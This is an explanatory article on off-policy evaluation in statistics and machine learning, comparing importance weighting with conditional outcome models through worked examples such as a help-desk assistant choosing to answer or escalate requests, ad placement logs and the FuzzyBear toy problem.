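# Importance weighting or a conditional model: estimating a new policy's results from old data

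## The question: what would a different policy have achieved?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made under a different rule. A company may have logs of which ad its system showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, and want to know how many clicks an untried system would have drawn from the same visitors. A hospital may have the charts of patients treated under one protocol and want to know how those patients would have fared under a protocol it has never used.

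The direct way to find out is to run the new policy. In a controlled experiment, or A/B test, a company splits its users at random, gives each group a different version of the system and compares the results. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) worked on ad placement for Microsoft's Bing search engine. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, they found such tests expensive and slow, because each one requires a complete implementation of the change, typically takes a couple of months, and competes with other tests for limited traffic. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that in medicine, a live trial of an untested rule can also be unethical. Estimates from old data are therefore often used to decide which policies to test live. *Beyond IPS* (2026) describes this situation in advertising, where engineers have many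 candidate policies but can try only a few on real users.

Each record in the logs contains a context z, the information that went into the decision; an action x, the choice that followed; and an outcome y, the result measured afterwards. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every context. A rule that always takes the same action in the same context is a policy with probabilities of 0 and 1. The logging policy, p(x|z), or "the probability of x given z", produced the actions in the records. The target policy, psi(x|z), is the one whose results the evaluator wants to know. The value of a policy is the average outcome it produces. The notation follows *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020). Many other papers write x for the context and a for the action, and some call the logging policy the behaviour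 policy.

### An assistant that answers or escalates

Suppose a software assistant on a help desk either answers a request itself or escalates it to a member of staff. Half the requests are routine and half are hard, and the assistant has a label that tells it which. Under the logging policy it answers 90% of the routine requests and 10% of the hard ones. The numbers are invented, but evaluators do face problems of this kind: *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses the logs of a health coach built on a large language model to evaluate other policies for choosing its tools and its style of reply. For the help desk, 1,000 logged requests would look like this on average:

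| Request | Action | Number logged | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Answer | 450 | 405 | 0.9 |
| Routine | Escalate | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Hard | Answer | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Hard | Escalate | 450 | 315 | 0.7 |

The value of the logging policy is 780 successes in 1,000, or 0.78. A manager proposes that the assistant should always answer. In the logs, 425 of the 500 requests that the assistant answered succeeded, a rate of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the escalated requests. At first glance, always answering seems to save staff time and raise the success rate.

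The target policy would lower the success rate considerably. It would answer all 500 routine requests, of which 450 would succeed, and all 500 hard ones, of which 200 would succeed, giving 650 successes and a value of 0.65. Even escalating every request would do better, at 0.75.

The raw rate is misleading because the logging policy mostly answered easy requests. Nine in ten of the requests it answered were routine, so the rate among them is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. The target policy would have to answer every request, and only half of all requests are routine, so its rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) makes the same distinction between the risk in the treated and the risk if everybody had been treated.

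Real data can mislead just as badly. Bottou and colleagues reprint a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure did better overall because doctors had given it mostly to patients with small stones. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones. Weighting each treatment's two success rates by that common mix gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure, nearly the reverse of the raw figures. These corrected figures are right only if stone size was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and the result.

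### Replacing one factor

The help-desk calculation is an instance of a general formula. The logs arise in three steps: a context arrives, the logging policy picks an action, and an outcome follows. The probability of a complete record is the product of three factors, one for each step:

p(z, x, y) = p(z) × p(x|z) × p(y|z,x)

Here p(z) describes the mix of contexts and p(y|z,x) describes how outcomes depend on context and action. Rezende and colleagues define an intervention as a change that replaces one or more factors of such a product with new ones. Switching policies is an intervention on the middle factor alone. The evaluator takes out p(x|z), puts in psi(x|z) and leaves the rest as it was. Adding up over all contexts and actions then gives the interventional distribution, the distribution of outcomes if the target policy replaced the logging policy and nothing else changed:

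p_psi(y) = Σ_z Σ_x p(z) × psi(x|z) × p(y|z,x)

Most evaluators want only its mean, which is the value of the target policy:

V(psi) = Σ_z Σ_x p(z) × psi(x|z) × E[y|z,x]

E[y|z,x] is the average outcome when action x follows context z. In the help-desk example, these averages are the four success rates. With psi(answer|z) = 1 for both kinds of request, the escalation terms are zero and the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Replacing psi with the logging policy's probabilities gives 0.78, as expected.

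*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) derives this formula from a causal reading of probability, in which an action overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Pearl writes do(x) for setting an action from outside, to distinguish this from observing that the action occurred. Always answering is the simplest case, since it sets x to "answer" for every request. The success rate is 0.85 given x = answer and 0.65 given do(x = answer).

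The same replacement works inside much larger systems. Bottou and colleagues describe Bing's ad placement as a product of nine factors. These range from the user's intention and the available ads, through queries, bids, scores and prices, to clicks and revenue. To evaluate a new scoring model, they replace one factor and keep the other eight. They don't need to know why users click, because the factor for clicks stays the same.

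### What stays put when only the policy changes

The formula assumes that two things stay the same under the new policy. The first is the mix of contexts, p(z). Pearl's reason is that the action doesn't affect the context, so controlling the action can't change it. The second is the outcome mechanism, p(y|z,x). Once the context and the action are known, it should make no difference which policy chose the action. For example, an answer to a hard request works equally often whether the old policy or the new one sent it. The second assumption holds as long as no hidden cause influenced both the logged actions and the outcomes.

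Neither form of stability holds for probabilities in general. The same help-desk logs also factor as p(x) × p(z|x) × p(y|z,x), with the action first and the context second. Under the logging policy, the assistant answers half of all requests, and 10% of the answered requests are hard. Under the target policy, it answers all of them, and 50% are hard. Both p(x) and p(z|x) have changed, although the only change in the world is the policy. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the general principle that changing one mechanism tends to disturb many terms at once in a factorization that does not follow the causal order. The raw rate of 0.85 was wrong because it averages over p(z|x), which depends on the logging policy.

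A change of policy is also easier to handle than most other changes between old data and new circumstances. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) distinguishes a shift in the contexts from a shift in the relation between contexts and outcomes. If a product launch brings in more hard requests, the help desk can count the new requests and correct for the new mix. If the product changes and old answers stop working, the help desk can't tell from the old logs how much less effective those answers have become. For this second kind of shift, the paper uses worst-case guarantees. When the policy changes, the evaluator doesn't have to guess the size of the shift, because the new policy is a written rule and a well-kept log contains the old one.

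The difficulty is coverage, because the new policy may favour actions that the data hardly contain. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) does not treat a mismatch between a learned policy and the data it came from as evidence that the environment has changed.

In real systems, the requirement that p(z) stay fixed holds only up to a point. Bottou and colleagues call it an isolation assumption, meaning that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others, and they give an example of its failure. A search engine that shows too many irrelevant advertisements trains its users to ignore advertisements, and the effect becomes measurable only after weeks. On the help desk, people whose hard problems keep getting poor answers may stop writing in, which would change p(z). The figure of 0.65 describes what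 the target policy would have achieved on the logged requests if nobody had reacted to the switch. Bottou and colleagues recommend checking this assumption by tracking further measures, such as human ratings of how relevant the advertisements are.

### Averages and individual cases

Researchers often call an estimate like 0.65 counterfactual because it concerns something that did not happen. The word also applies to the much harder question of whether a particular request, which the assistant escalated and a colleague solved, would have failed if the assistant had answered it.

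The logs cannot be used to determine what share of hard requests escalation would solve and an answer would not. Answering succeeds on 40% of hard requests and escalating on 70%. If escalation solves every request that an answer would solve, the share is 30%. If answers would solve every request that escalation would not, it is 60%. Any share from 30% to 60% fits the same four success rates, and the value of always answering is 0.65 in every case. More data does not narrow the range, because no request ever receives both actions.

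Hernán and Robins illustrate this with 20 imaginary heart patients, specifying whether each would die with a transplant and without one. Ten would die if all had a transplant and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) explains that even a randomized experiment would miss this, because it identifies the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately and does not identify how the two outcomes are related in one person. The paper warns against using a population average to support a claim about an individual. Individual claims need further assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Oberst and Sontag that several causal models can agree on the whole interventional distribution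 and still disagree about individual cases; Oberst and Sontag choose among the models by assuming a particular random mechanism. Off-policy evaluation, in the sense used here, needs only the average.

### Two methods and three measures of error

An evaluator with a finite set of logs does not know the success rates in the table, so they have to estimate V(psi), and there are two basic methods. Reweighting multiplies each logged outcome by its importance weight, psi(x|z)/p(x|z), and averages the results, so a record counts for more when its action is more likely under the target policy than under the logging policy. The conditional-model method fits a model of the outcome given context and action, then averages the model's predictions over the logged contexts and the target policy's actions.

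To compare them, imagine that the logging policy ran many times over and produced many data sets of the same size, each with its own estimate. The bias of a method is the average of those estimates minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much the answer depends on the luck of the sample. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it splits exactly into the other two:

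mean squared error = bias² + variance

The raw success rate among answered requests has a bias of 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20. With 1,000 logged requests, about 500 of them answered, its variance is roughly 0.85 × 0.15 / 500, or 0.0003. The mean squared error is then about 0.0403, of which 0.04 is squared bias. With a million records, the variance would be almost zero, but the squared bias would still be 0.04. The success rate from a live trial of the target policy on six requests would have no bias and a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 / 6, about 0.038, so its mean squared error would be lower than that of the raw rate from a million logged requests.

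The two proper methods tend to err in different ways. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) gives the usual summary: the conditional model can have low variance but is biased if its form is wrong, while reweighting is unbiased when the logging probabilities are correct, but its estimates can vary widely when those probabilities are small or the two policies differ greatly. Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy may take.

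Mean squared error is the sum of variance and squared bias, so it can favour a biased method. Douglas and colleagues show that with few records or very many actions, leaving some actions out of the logging policy can reduce the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. They also describe an extreme case in which the logs contain only actions that the target policy would never take, so every weight and every estimate is zero. Such an estimate has no variance, and in a small sample its mean squared error can be lower than that of an unbiased but noisy one, even though it contains no information about the target policy.

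## Checking that the logs can answer the question

An evaluator has to check three things before computing a weight or fitting a model. The logged context must contain everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. The logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy may take. The log should also record the probability with which the logging policy chose each action. If the context is incomplete, or the logging policy could never take one of the target policy's actions, both methods still return a plausible number, and more data will not correct the error.

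### The context must block every back door

Suppose someone deletes the label that marks help-desk requests as routine or hard. A conditional model can then fit only the success rate for each action, which is 0.85 for answered requests, so it predicts 0.85 for a policy of always answering, although the true value is still 0.65. Reweighting gives the same wrong estimate if the evaluator estimates the logging probabilities from the same reduced log. The assistant answered half of all requests, so each answered request gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the weighted average is 2 × 425 / 1,000 = 0.85.

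The difficulty of a request is a confounder, a variable that influenced both the action and the outcome. Pearl's backdoor condition is a test of whether a log contains enough to remove such influences. In a diagram with an arrow from every cause to its effect, a back door is a route between action and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the action. Such a route can make the two move together even if the action does nothing. The context z meets the condition if it blocks every back door and the action does not affect z. Rezende and colleagues note that z can block a hidden cause by carrying either all of its influence on the action or all of its influence on the outcome. When z meets the condition, the formula for the interventional distribution holds, and using it is called backdoor adjustment.

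When software made the logged decisions, z only has to include what the software used. A customer's patience may affect whether an answer succeeds, but if the assistant had no information about that patience beyond z, the patience can't have influenced the choice except through z. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies hidden variables of this kind, which affect the context and the outcome but not the action directly. They cause problems when the environment also changes, for example when a hospital adopts a policy based on another hospital's data.

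Human decisions are harder to check, because a doctor may notice things that aren't recorded in the chart. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, point out that overlap is the only one of the usual assumptions behind a causal estimate that is testable even in principle. So an evaluator has to use knowledge of how people or programs made the decisions to argue that z is complete.

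Bing's logs show how fragile such a defence can be. Bottou and colleagues took 4,000 result pages and checked whether users clicked the second advertisement more often when the first was strong, meaning that it had a high predicted click rate. Users clicked the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages with a strong first one and on 6.2% of the others. The order reversed when the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate. Where that rate was low, users clicked the second advertisement on 4.8% of pages with a strong first one and 5.1% of the others. Where it was high, the figures were 15.6% and 18.1%. The likely confounder is the user's intention, since people who want to buy something click more on every advertisement. The split removes some of its influence, but Bottou and colleagues warn that other, unknown confounders could reverse the conclusion again.

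### A model that learns the old policy's habits

Rezende and colleagues use a toy problem called FuzzyBear to show what goes wrong when a conditional model omits part of z. An agent (a decision-making program) walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It can hug the bear or run away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. Always hugging therefore earns an average reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

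Now suppose that the data come from a careful agent, which nearly always hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, and that a model predicts the reward from the actions alone. Rezende and colleagues call this a partial model, because it leaves out some of what the agent observed. Engineers build partial models for a good reason: many agents see the world through images, and predicting every future image is slow and difficult. Here z is the kind of bear, and the model fits p(y|x) where it needed p(y|z,x):

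p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z,x) / Σ_z p(z) p(x|z)

The logging policy, p(x|z), appears in this formula, so the prediction depends on who collected the data. If the agent hugged 95% of the teddies and 5% of the grizzlies, 95% of the recorded hugs involved a teddy, and the model predicts 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925. If the agent had hugged only teddies, the prediction would be 1. Both predictions are high because the agent avoided grizzlies, which it would no longer do under a policy of hugging every bear.

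In a second version, AvoidFuzzyBear, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. The best behaviour in the forest, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home. A planner that relies on the partial model chooses the forest because the model predicts a reward close to 1 there. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical parallel, in which a model could learn from patient records that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

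### Recording a variable between state and action

One solution is to collect data with a policy that ignores the bear, but in a complex environment such a policy needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. Rezende and colleagues instead record an extra variable between the agent's internal state and its action. The state affects the action only through this variable, so the variable blocks the back-door path. It can be much smaller than the state. For example, it can be the action the agent intended before any random exploration, or the probabilities it gave to the possible actions.

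The agent observes the bear and selects an action, which the program records as the intended action. Then, with a small probability, the program substitutes an action drawn at random. Most recorded hugs follow an intention to hug, but a few follow an intention to run, and those involve grizzlies. From a perfectly careful agent's data, the model learns that a hug earns 1 after an intention to hug and −0.5 after an intention to run. The two intentions are equally common, so the model correctly estimates that hugging every bear earns 0.25 on average and that carrying out every intention earns 0.5.

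Recorded probabilities can make up for a missing label in the help-desk log in the same way. If each record shows the probability of the action taken, 405 of the 425 successful answers have a recorded probability of 0.9 and the other 20 have 0.1. Reweighting then gives the correct value, (405/0.9 + 20/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.65.

In exchange, the evaluator can assess fewer policies. Under a new policy, the recorded variable must still depend on the agent's state as it did in the data. The policy can change only how actions are chosen, using the starting state, earlier actions and the recorded variables. If the logs record only intended actions, an evaluator could assess a policy of always doing the opposite of the intention, but not one of hugging only small bears. Reading notes on the paper *Causally Correct Partial Models* give this restriction as the reason planning with the corrected model does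 not always find the best policy.

Rezende and colleagues first tested the remedy without any sampling error. For each of 500 random policies in FuzzyBear, they calculated what each kind of model would predict after perfect training on that policy's data. The best plan in the corrected model was always worth at least as much as the logging policy, and its predicted value was always achievable in the real environment. The uncorrected model's predictions became more optimistic as the logging policy improved. With data from the best policy, it predicted a value of 1, although no policy can achieve more than 0.5.

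They then trained models on AvoidFuzzyBear data from an agent that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. A policy trained inside the uncorrected model earned less than 0.6, though the model predicted more, while one trained inside the corrected model earned the predicted 0.6. In MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game with randomly moving ghosts, planning with the uncorrected model also scored noticeably lower. The drop was smaller with a planning method based on DeepMind's MuZero, partly because MuZero also learns a correct value for the first action by itself.

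The last test used a three-dimensional maze in which food appears at random on the left or the right. The uncorrected model generated food too often in its simulated walks, while the corrected one generated it about half the time, as it should. But later in training, the agent's choices became nearly deterministic, and the corrected model became too optimistic as well. The recorded variable still blocked the backdoor path, but the agent had almost stopped taking the alternative actions. Rezende and colleagues advise keeping some random exploration throughout training.

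### What happens without overlap

The late maze results come from a loss of overlap. Suppose the help-desk assistant had never answered a hard request but had treated routine ones as before. The reweighted estimate for a policy of always answering would give each of the 405 successful routine answers a weight of 1/0.9, for a result of 450 / 1,000 = 0.45. The true value is 0.65. The estimate misses the 200 successes that answering hard requests would have produced, because the log contains no answers to hard requests.

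*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that this holds in general. Reweighting underestimates the value by exactly the average outcome the target policy would have obtained from the unsupported actions, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. In effect, every missing case counts as an outcome of zero. If outcomes run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible score, so the error favours policies that take untried actions. In the paper's example, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, reweighting may select it even with unlimited data.

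The average weight over all records should be close to 1, so an average well below 1 is a warning sign. In this example it is 450 × (1/0.9) / 1,000 = 0.5. The shortfall equals the share of the target policy's actions that the logging policy never took.

A conditional model gives no such warning, because it fills the gap by extrapolating. If it assumed that answering raises the success rate by 0.1 for every kind of request, it would predict 0.8 for hard requests, whose true rate is 0.4. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) measured such an error on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, during which the site had chosen its featured articles uniformly at random. They drew a subset of visits that imitated a logging policy that never showed the less promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then used this subset to evaluate policies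 that would show those articles to some of these users. A fitted model alone overestimated these policies' click rate, as measured in the full random data, and its error grew as the share of visits without overlap rose from 4.3% to 16.8%.

Probabilities that are tiny but not zero cause a milder form of the same problem. They give weighted estimates a high variance, which Bonvini and colleagues regard as an appropriate signal of how uncertain the answer is. A simple regression may look more stable because it extrapolates, but extrapolating replaces the variance with bias.

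A more detailed z is more likely to include every confounder, but it also reduces overlap, because it leaves fewer contexts in which the logging policy took more than one action. If the policy always takes the same action in the same context, there is no overlap. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that real systems often use such policies, and that their logs contain no information about the outcomes of actions never chosen.

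### Logging the probabilities at the moment of decision

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose news stories for the MSN home page, among other tasks. The system records the context, the action and the action's probability together when it makes each decision, and attaches the outcome later.

The researchers had seen logs go wrong in several ways. Some logs store a pointer to a database entry instead of the context itself, and another process updates the entry before anyone analyses it. At MSN, editors sometimes lock a story in place, overriding the system's choice. A typical log then records the editors' story with the probability of the story the system had picked, so any weight computed from that record is wrong. Outcomes that arrive at different speeds also cause bias, because "clickbait" articles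 get clicks quickly and can look better than stories that take longer to attract a click. To prevent this, the system waits a fixed time for every outcome, ten minutes at MSN, before releasing the record for analysis. It also records which policy version made each decision and derives its random numbers from recorded keys, so engineers can reproduce any choice later.

If nobody recorded the probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate them by modelling the logging policy. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (Kennedy, 2017) explains how this affects simple reweighting. When the probabilities are known, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Estimated probabilities generally achieve that rate only if they come from a parametric model (one with a fixed number of coefficients) whose form is exactly right,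 which Kennedy considers an unreasonable assumption outside randomized trials. The estimates also depend on the recorded context being complete. Without the difficulty label, estimated probabilities gave 0.85 for always answering, while logged probabilities gave the correct 0.65. And if an action never appears in a certain context, the evaluator can't tell from estimated probabilities whether it was rare or impossible.

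### Randomising, bounding or asking a milder question

When the logs fail a check, the most thorough remedy is to collect better ones. Choosing actions at random deals with both confounding and overlap. Bottou and colleagues point out that a random choice is independent of all confounders, known and unknown. The probabilities don't have to be equal. Agarwal and colleagues describe epsilon-greedy, a simple scheme that picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the usual policy. MSN set ε to 33%, so with 20 candidate stories each would have at least a 1.65% chance. In a two-week test on one part of the page, the system's click rate was still more than 25% higher than that of the editors' ordering. Analysts can use the same randomized records to evaluate many policies, including ones nobody had thought of when the data was collected. However, some actions are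 too harmful or expensive to try at random, and new logging can't repair old data.

An evaluator who can't collect new data can report a range. Khan and colleagues divide the value into the part that the logs support, which they estimate as usual, and the part they don't, which they bound. The simplest bounds, due to the economist Charles Manski, assume the worst possible outcome in every unsupported case for the lower bound and the best possible outcome for the upper. For an assistant that never answered hard requests, the supported part is 0.45 and the hard requests, which are half of the total, could add between 0 and 0.5, so the value of always answering lies between 0.45 and 0.95. That range is too wide to show whether always answering would beat the logging policy, which scores 0.795 in this version of the example.

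Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar contexts have similar average outcomes. Suppose each request had a difficulty score from 0 to 1, and the assistant had answered only requests that scored up to 0.5, with a success rate of 0.7 at 0.5. If the success rate can change by at most L = 1 per unit of difficulty, it must lie between 0.6 and 0.8 at a score of 0.6, and between 0.3 and 1 at a score of 0.9, so the bounds widen with distance from the data. On the Yahoo records, assuming L = 1 made the ranges 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski's.

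Choosing L requires outside knowledge. The data can show that a value is too small but not that it is large enough, because outcomes may change faster where there are no records. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the decision and working out which values of L would support it. In their example, one new policy is sure to reach a click rate of 4.5% if L is at most 0.5. The evaluator can then judge whether that limit is plausible.

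The remaining option is to evaluate a smaller change in policy. Sachdeva and colleagues consider removing unsupported actions from the target policy, or considering only policies that rarely use them. Medical researchers often trim their data by leaving out patients who were almost certain to receive one of the treatments. The estimate then describes only the patients who remain, and Bonvini and colleagues caution that this group can be hard to interpret because it depends on the sample and the fitted probabilities.

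Kennedy's incremental interventions keep everyone in the data. They apply to a choice between two options, such as treating or not treating, and multiply the odds of treatment by a fixed number δ. If the logging policy treats with probability π, the target policy treats with probability

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 1.5, a 50% chance becomes 60%, a 25% chance becomes 33%, and a 1% chance becomes about 1.5%. A chance of 0% or 100% doesn't change, so the target policy never takes an action that the logging policy ruled out, which means overlap holds automatically.

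The weights are also bounded. They are q/π = δ / (δπ + 1 − π) for treated cases and (1 − q)/(1 − π) = 1 / (δπ + 1 − π) for untreated ones. The denominator is a weighted average of δ and 1, so it lies between them. For δ above 1, a treated case has a weight between 1 and δ, and an untreated case has one between 1/δ and 1, however small π is.

On the original help-desk logs, doubling the odds of an answer would raise the assistant's chance of answering a routine request from 90% to 94.7%, and a hard one from 10% to 18.2%. The value would fall from 0.78 to about 0.77, and the largest weight would be 1.82, compared with 10 for always answering. Modest shifts like this can also be more feasible. Bonvini and colleagues discuss whether mental-health services prevent rearrest among people on probation. Courts require some people to attend and others hardly ever would, so it makes little sense to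 compare everyone attending with no one attending. Free transport, however, might well raise the odds of attending.

Kennedy describes these estimates as more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how results would vary if an action became somewhat more or less common, but are less useful for deciding who should receive it. The logging probabilities also define the target policy, so if they are wrong, the evaluator estimates the effect of a different change from the one intended.

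## Reweighting the logged outcomes

If the logs pass these checks, an evaluator can estimate the target policy's value by reweighting the logged outcomes, without modelling them. Pollsters do something similar when they have interviewed too few young people and count each young respondent as several.

### From the target mean to a weighted average

As an integral, which works like a sum but also covers continuous quantities such as prices, the value of the target policy is

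V(psi) = ∫ y × p(z) psi(x|z) p(y|z,x) dz dx dy

The evaluator has no records from this distribution, only records from the logging distribution, p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z,x). Multiplying and dividing by the logging distribution leaves the integral unchanged:

V(psi) = ∫ y × [p(z) psi(x|z) p(y|z,x) / p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z,x)] × p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z,x) dz dx dy

The mix of contexts, p(z), and the outcome mechanism, p(y|z,x), appear both above and below the line, so they cancel. The fraction shrinks to the importance weight, w = psi(x|z)/p(x|z), and the integral becomes an average over the logging distribution:

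V(psi) = ∫ y × w × p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z,x) dz dx dy = E_p[w y]

The evaluator can estimate that average from n logged records:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w_i y_i

This estimator is unbiased. By the last equation, each term w_i y_i has expected value V(psi), so the average of n such terms does too, however small n is. The proof makes no assumption about how outcomes depend on contexts and actions, because p(y|z,x) cancels and so never has to be estimated. It does require correct logging probabilities and overlap. Without overlap, part of the first integral has no counterpart in the logs.

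Bottou and colleagues state the cancellation as a general rule. The weight contains only the factors that the intervention removes and the ones that replace them, no matter how many factors describe the system.

### The help desk, reweighted

For the policy of always answering, psi(answer|z) is 1 and psi(escalate|z) is 0, so the weights for the 1,000 logged requests are:

| Request and action | Weight | Number logged | Successes | Weighted successes |
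|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, answered | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Hard, answered | 1/0.1 = 10 | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Escalated | 0 | 500 | 355 | 0 |

The weighted successes add up to 650, and 650/1,000 gives the correct value of 0.65. Each hard request that the assistant answered counts as ten hard requests: itself and nine that the assistant escalated. The escalated requests contribute nothing because the target policy never escalates.

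Real logs would differ from these average counts by chance. The standard error, which is the square root of the estimator's variance, measures the typical size of this error. The variance of w y in a single record is the average of w²y² minus the square of the mean of w y. The average of w²y² under the logging policy equals the average of w y² under the target policy (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). Here both equal 0.5 × 1.11 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2.5. Subtracting 0.65² leaves 2.08, so with 1,000 records the standard error is √(2.08/1,000) = 0.046.

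An approximate 95% interval therefore runs from 0.56 to 0.74. That is precise enough to show that always answering would do worse than the logging policy, which scores 0.78. A live trial on 1,000 requests would have had a standard error of 0.015. Most of the extra noise comes from the hard requests, of which the assistant answered only 50. If 25 of those had succeeded instead of 20, the estimate would have been 0.70.

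### Fitting a whole distribution of outcomes

Some evaluators need more than a mean. A planning program, for instance, may need a model from which it can draw simulated outcomes. Rezende and colleagues describe how to fit such a model, q(y), with a weighted likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the distribution that gives the logged outcomes the highest total log-probability. The weighted version multiplies each log-probability by the record's importance weight:

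L(q) = (1/n) Σ w_i log q(y_i)

The earlier derivation works for any function of the outcome, so L(q) estimates the average of log q(y) under the target policy. That average is highest when q is the interventional distribution. In the help desk example, the only unknown in q(y) is the probability of success, which we also write as q. The weighted successes add up to 650 and the weighted failures to 45 × 1.11 + 30 × 10 = 350, so L(q) = 0.65 log q + 0.35 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.65.

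Rezende and colleagues call this approach mathematically sound but object that every new target policy requires a new fit. The weights contain psi, so changing the policy changes every term of L(q). If q is a large neural network, a planner comparing hundreds of policies has to train hundreds of networks. A conditional model of p(y|z,x) does not contain psi, so the planner can fit it once and average its predictions over any policy. They also object that the weights vary widely when the policies differ greatly.

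Resampling also requires a new sample and a new round of training for each intervention. Little and Badawy (2020) describe the method in *Causal bootstrapping*. They draw records at random from the log with probabilities proportional to their weights, which produces a data set that looks as if it came from the intervention. Any standard learning algorithm can then be trained on it without modification. They tested this on images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, with brightness as a confounder because one digit was usually brighter than the other. A classifier trained on the original images reached 96% accuracy on similar images but only 58%, close to chance, once brightness no longer depended on the digit. A classifier trained on the resampled images scored above 90% in both cases.

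The objection does not apply to an evaluator who wants only the mean outcome or another average, such as the share of requests solved within an hour. The outcomes and the logging probabilities stay the same, so a new policy requires new weights and a new average, but no fitting. Suppose the manager's second proposal is to answer every routine request and escalate every hard one. The 450 routine answers and the 450 hard escalations now have weights of 1/0.9, and all other records have a weight of zero. Those 900 requests include 405 + 315 = 720 successes, so the estimate is 720/0.9/1,000 = 0.80, slightly better than the logging policy. Its standard error is only 0.016, because this policy is close to the one that produced the logs.

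### Dividing by the total weight

In a small sample, the plain weighted average can give a success rate above 1. Suppose a log of 20 requests contains two answered hard requests, both successful, and nine answered routine ones, eight of them successful. The estimated success rate is (2 × 10 + 8 × 1.11)/20 = 1.44. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out a related flaw. Adding a constant to every outcome should raise the estimate by that constant, but the estimate rises by the constant times the average weight, which is rarely exactly 1 in a real sample.

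These flaws become serious when a program searches many policies for the one with the highest estimate. In an example adapted from Swaminathan and Joachims, there are 100 contexts and 100 actions. In each context, the matching action scores 2 and every other action scores 1, and the logging policy chooses uniformly at random. If no context appears twice in the log, some policy always chooses the logged action. Its weights are all 100, so its estimated value is at least 100, although no policy can score more than 2.

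Self-normalisation fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

self-normalised estimate = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

The result is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it must lie within their range, and adding a constant to every outcome shifts it by that constant. The policy that copies the log now gets the average logged score, about 1.01. In the log of 20 requests, the estimate falls from 1.44 to 0.96, which is possible but still far too high.

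Dividing by a random quantity introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it usually makes the estimate less noisy. In large samples, the estimate's variance is approximately the average of w²(y − V)², divided by n, where V is the target policy's value. For the policy of always answering, that gives a standard error of 0.040, compared with 0.046 for the plain average. If chance had produced 60 answered hard requests instead of 50, with 24 successes, and everything else had stayed as expected, the plain estimate would be (450 + 240)/1,000 = 0.69. The weights would add up to 1,100, so the self-normalised estimate would be 690/1,100 = 0.63, closer to the true value of 0.65.

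Self-normalising a reweighting estimator can reduce its variance by much more than it increases its squared bias. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports that, for rankings of 14 items, self-normalising one such estimator cut its variance from 313.7 to 6.5 and raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that another correction does at least as well in large samples. It subtracts a fixed baseline b from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

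baseline-corrected estimate = b + (1/n) Σ w_i (y_i − b)

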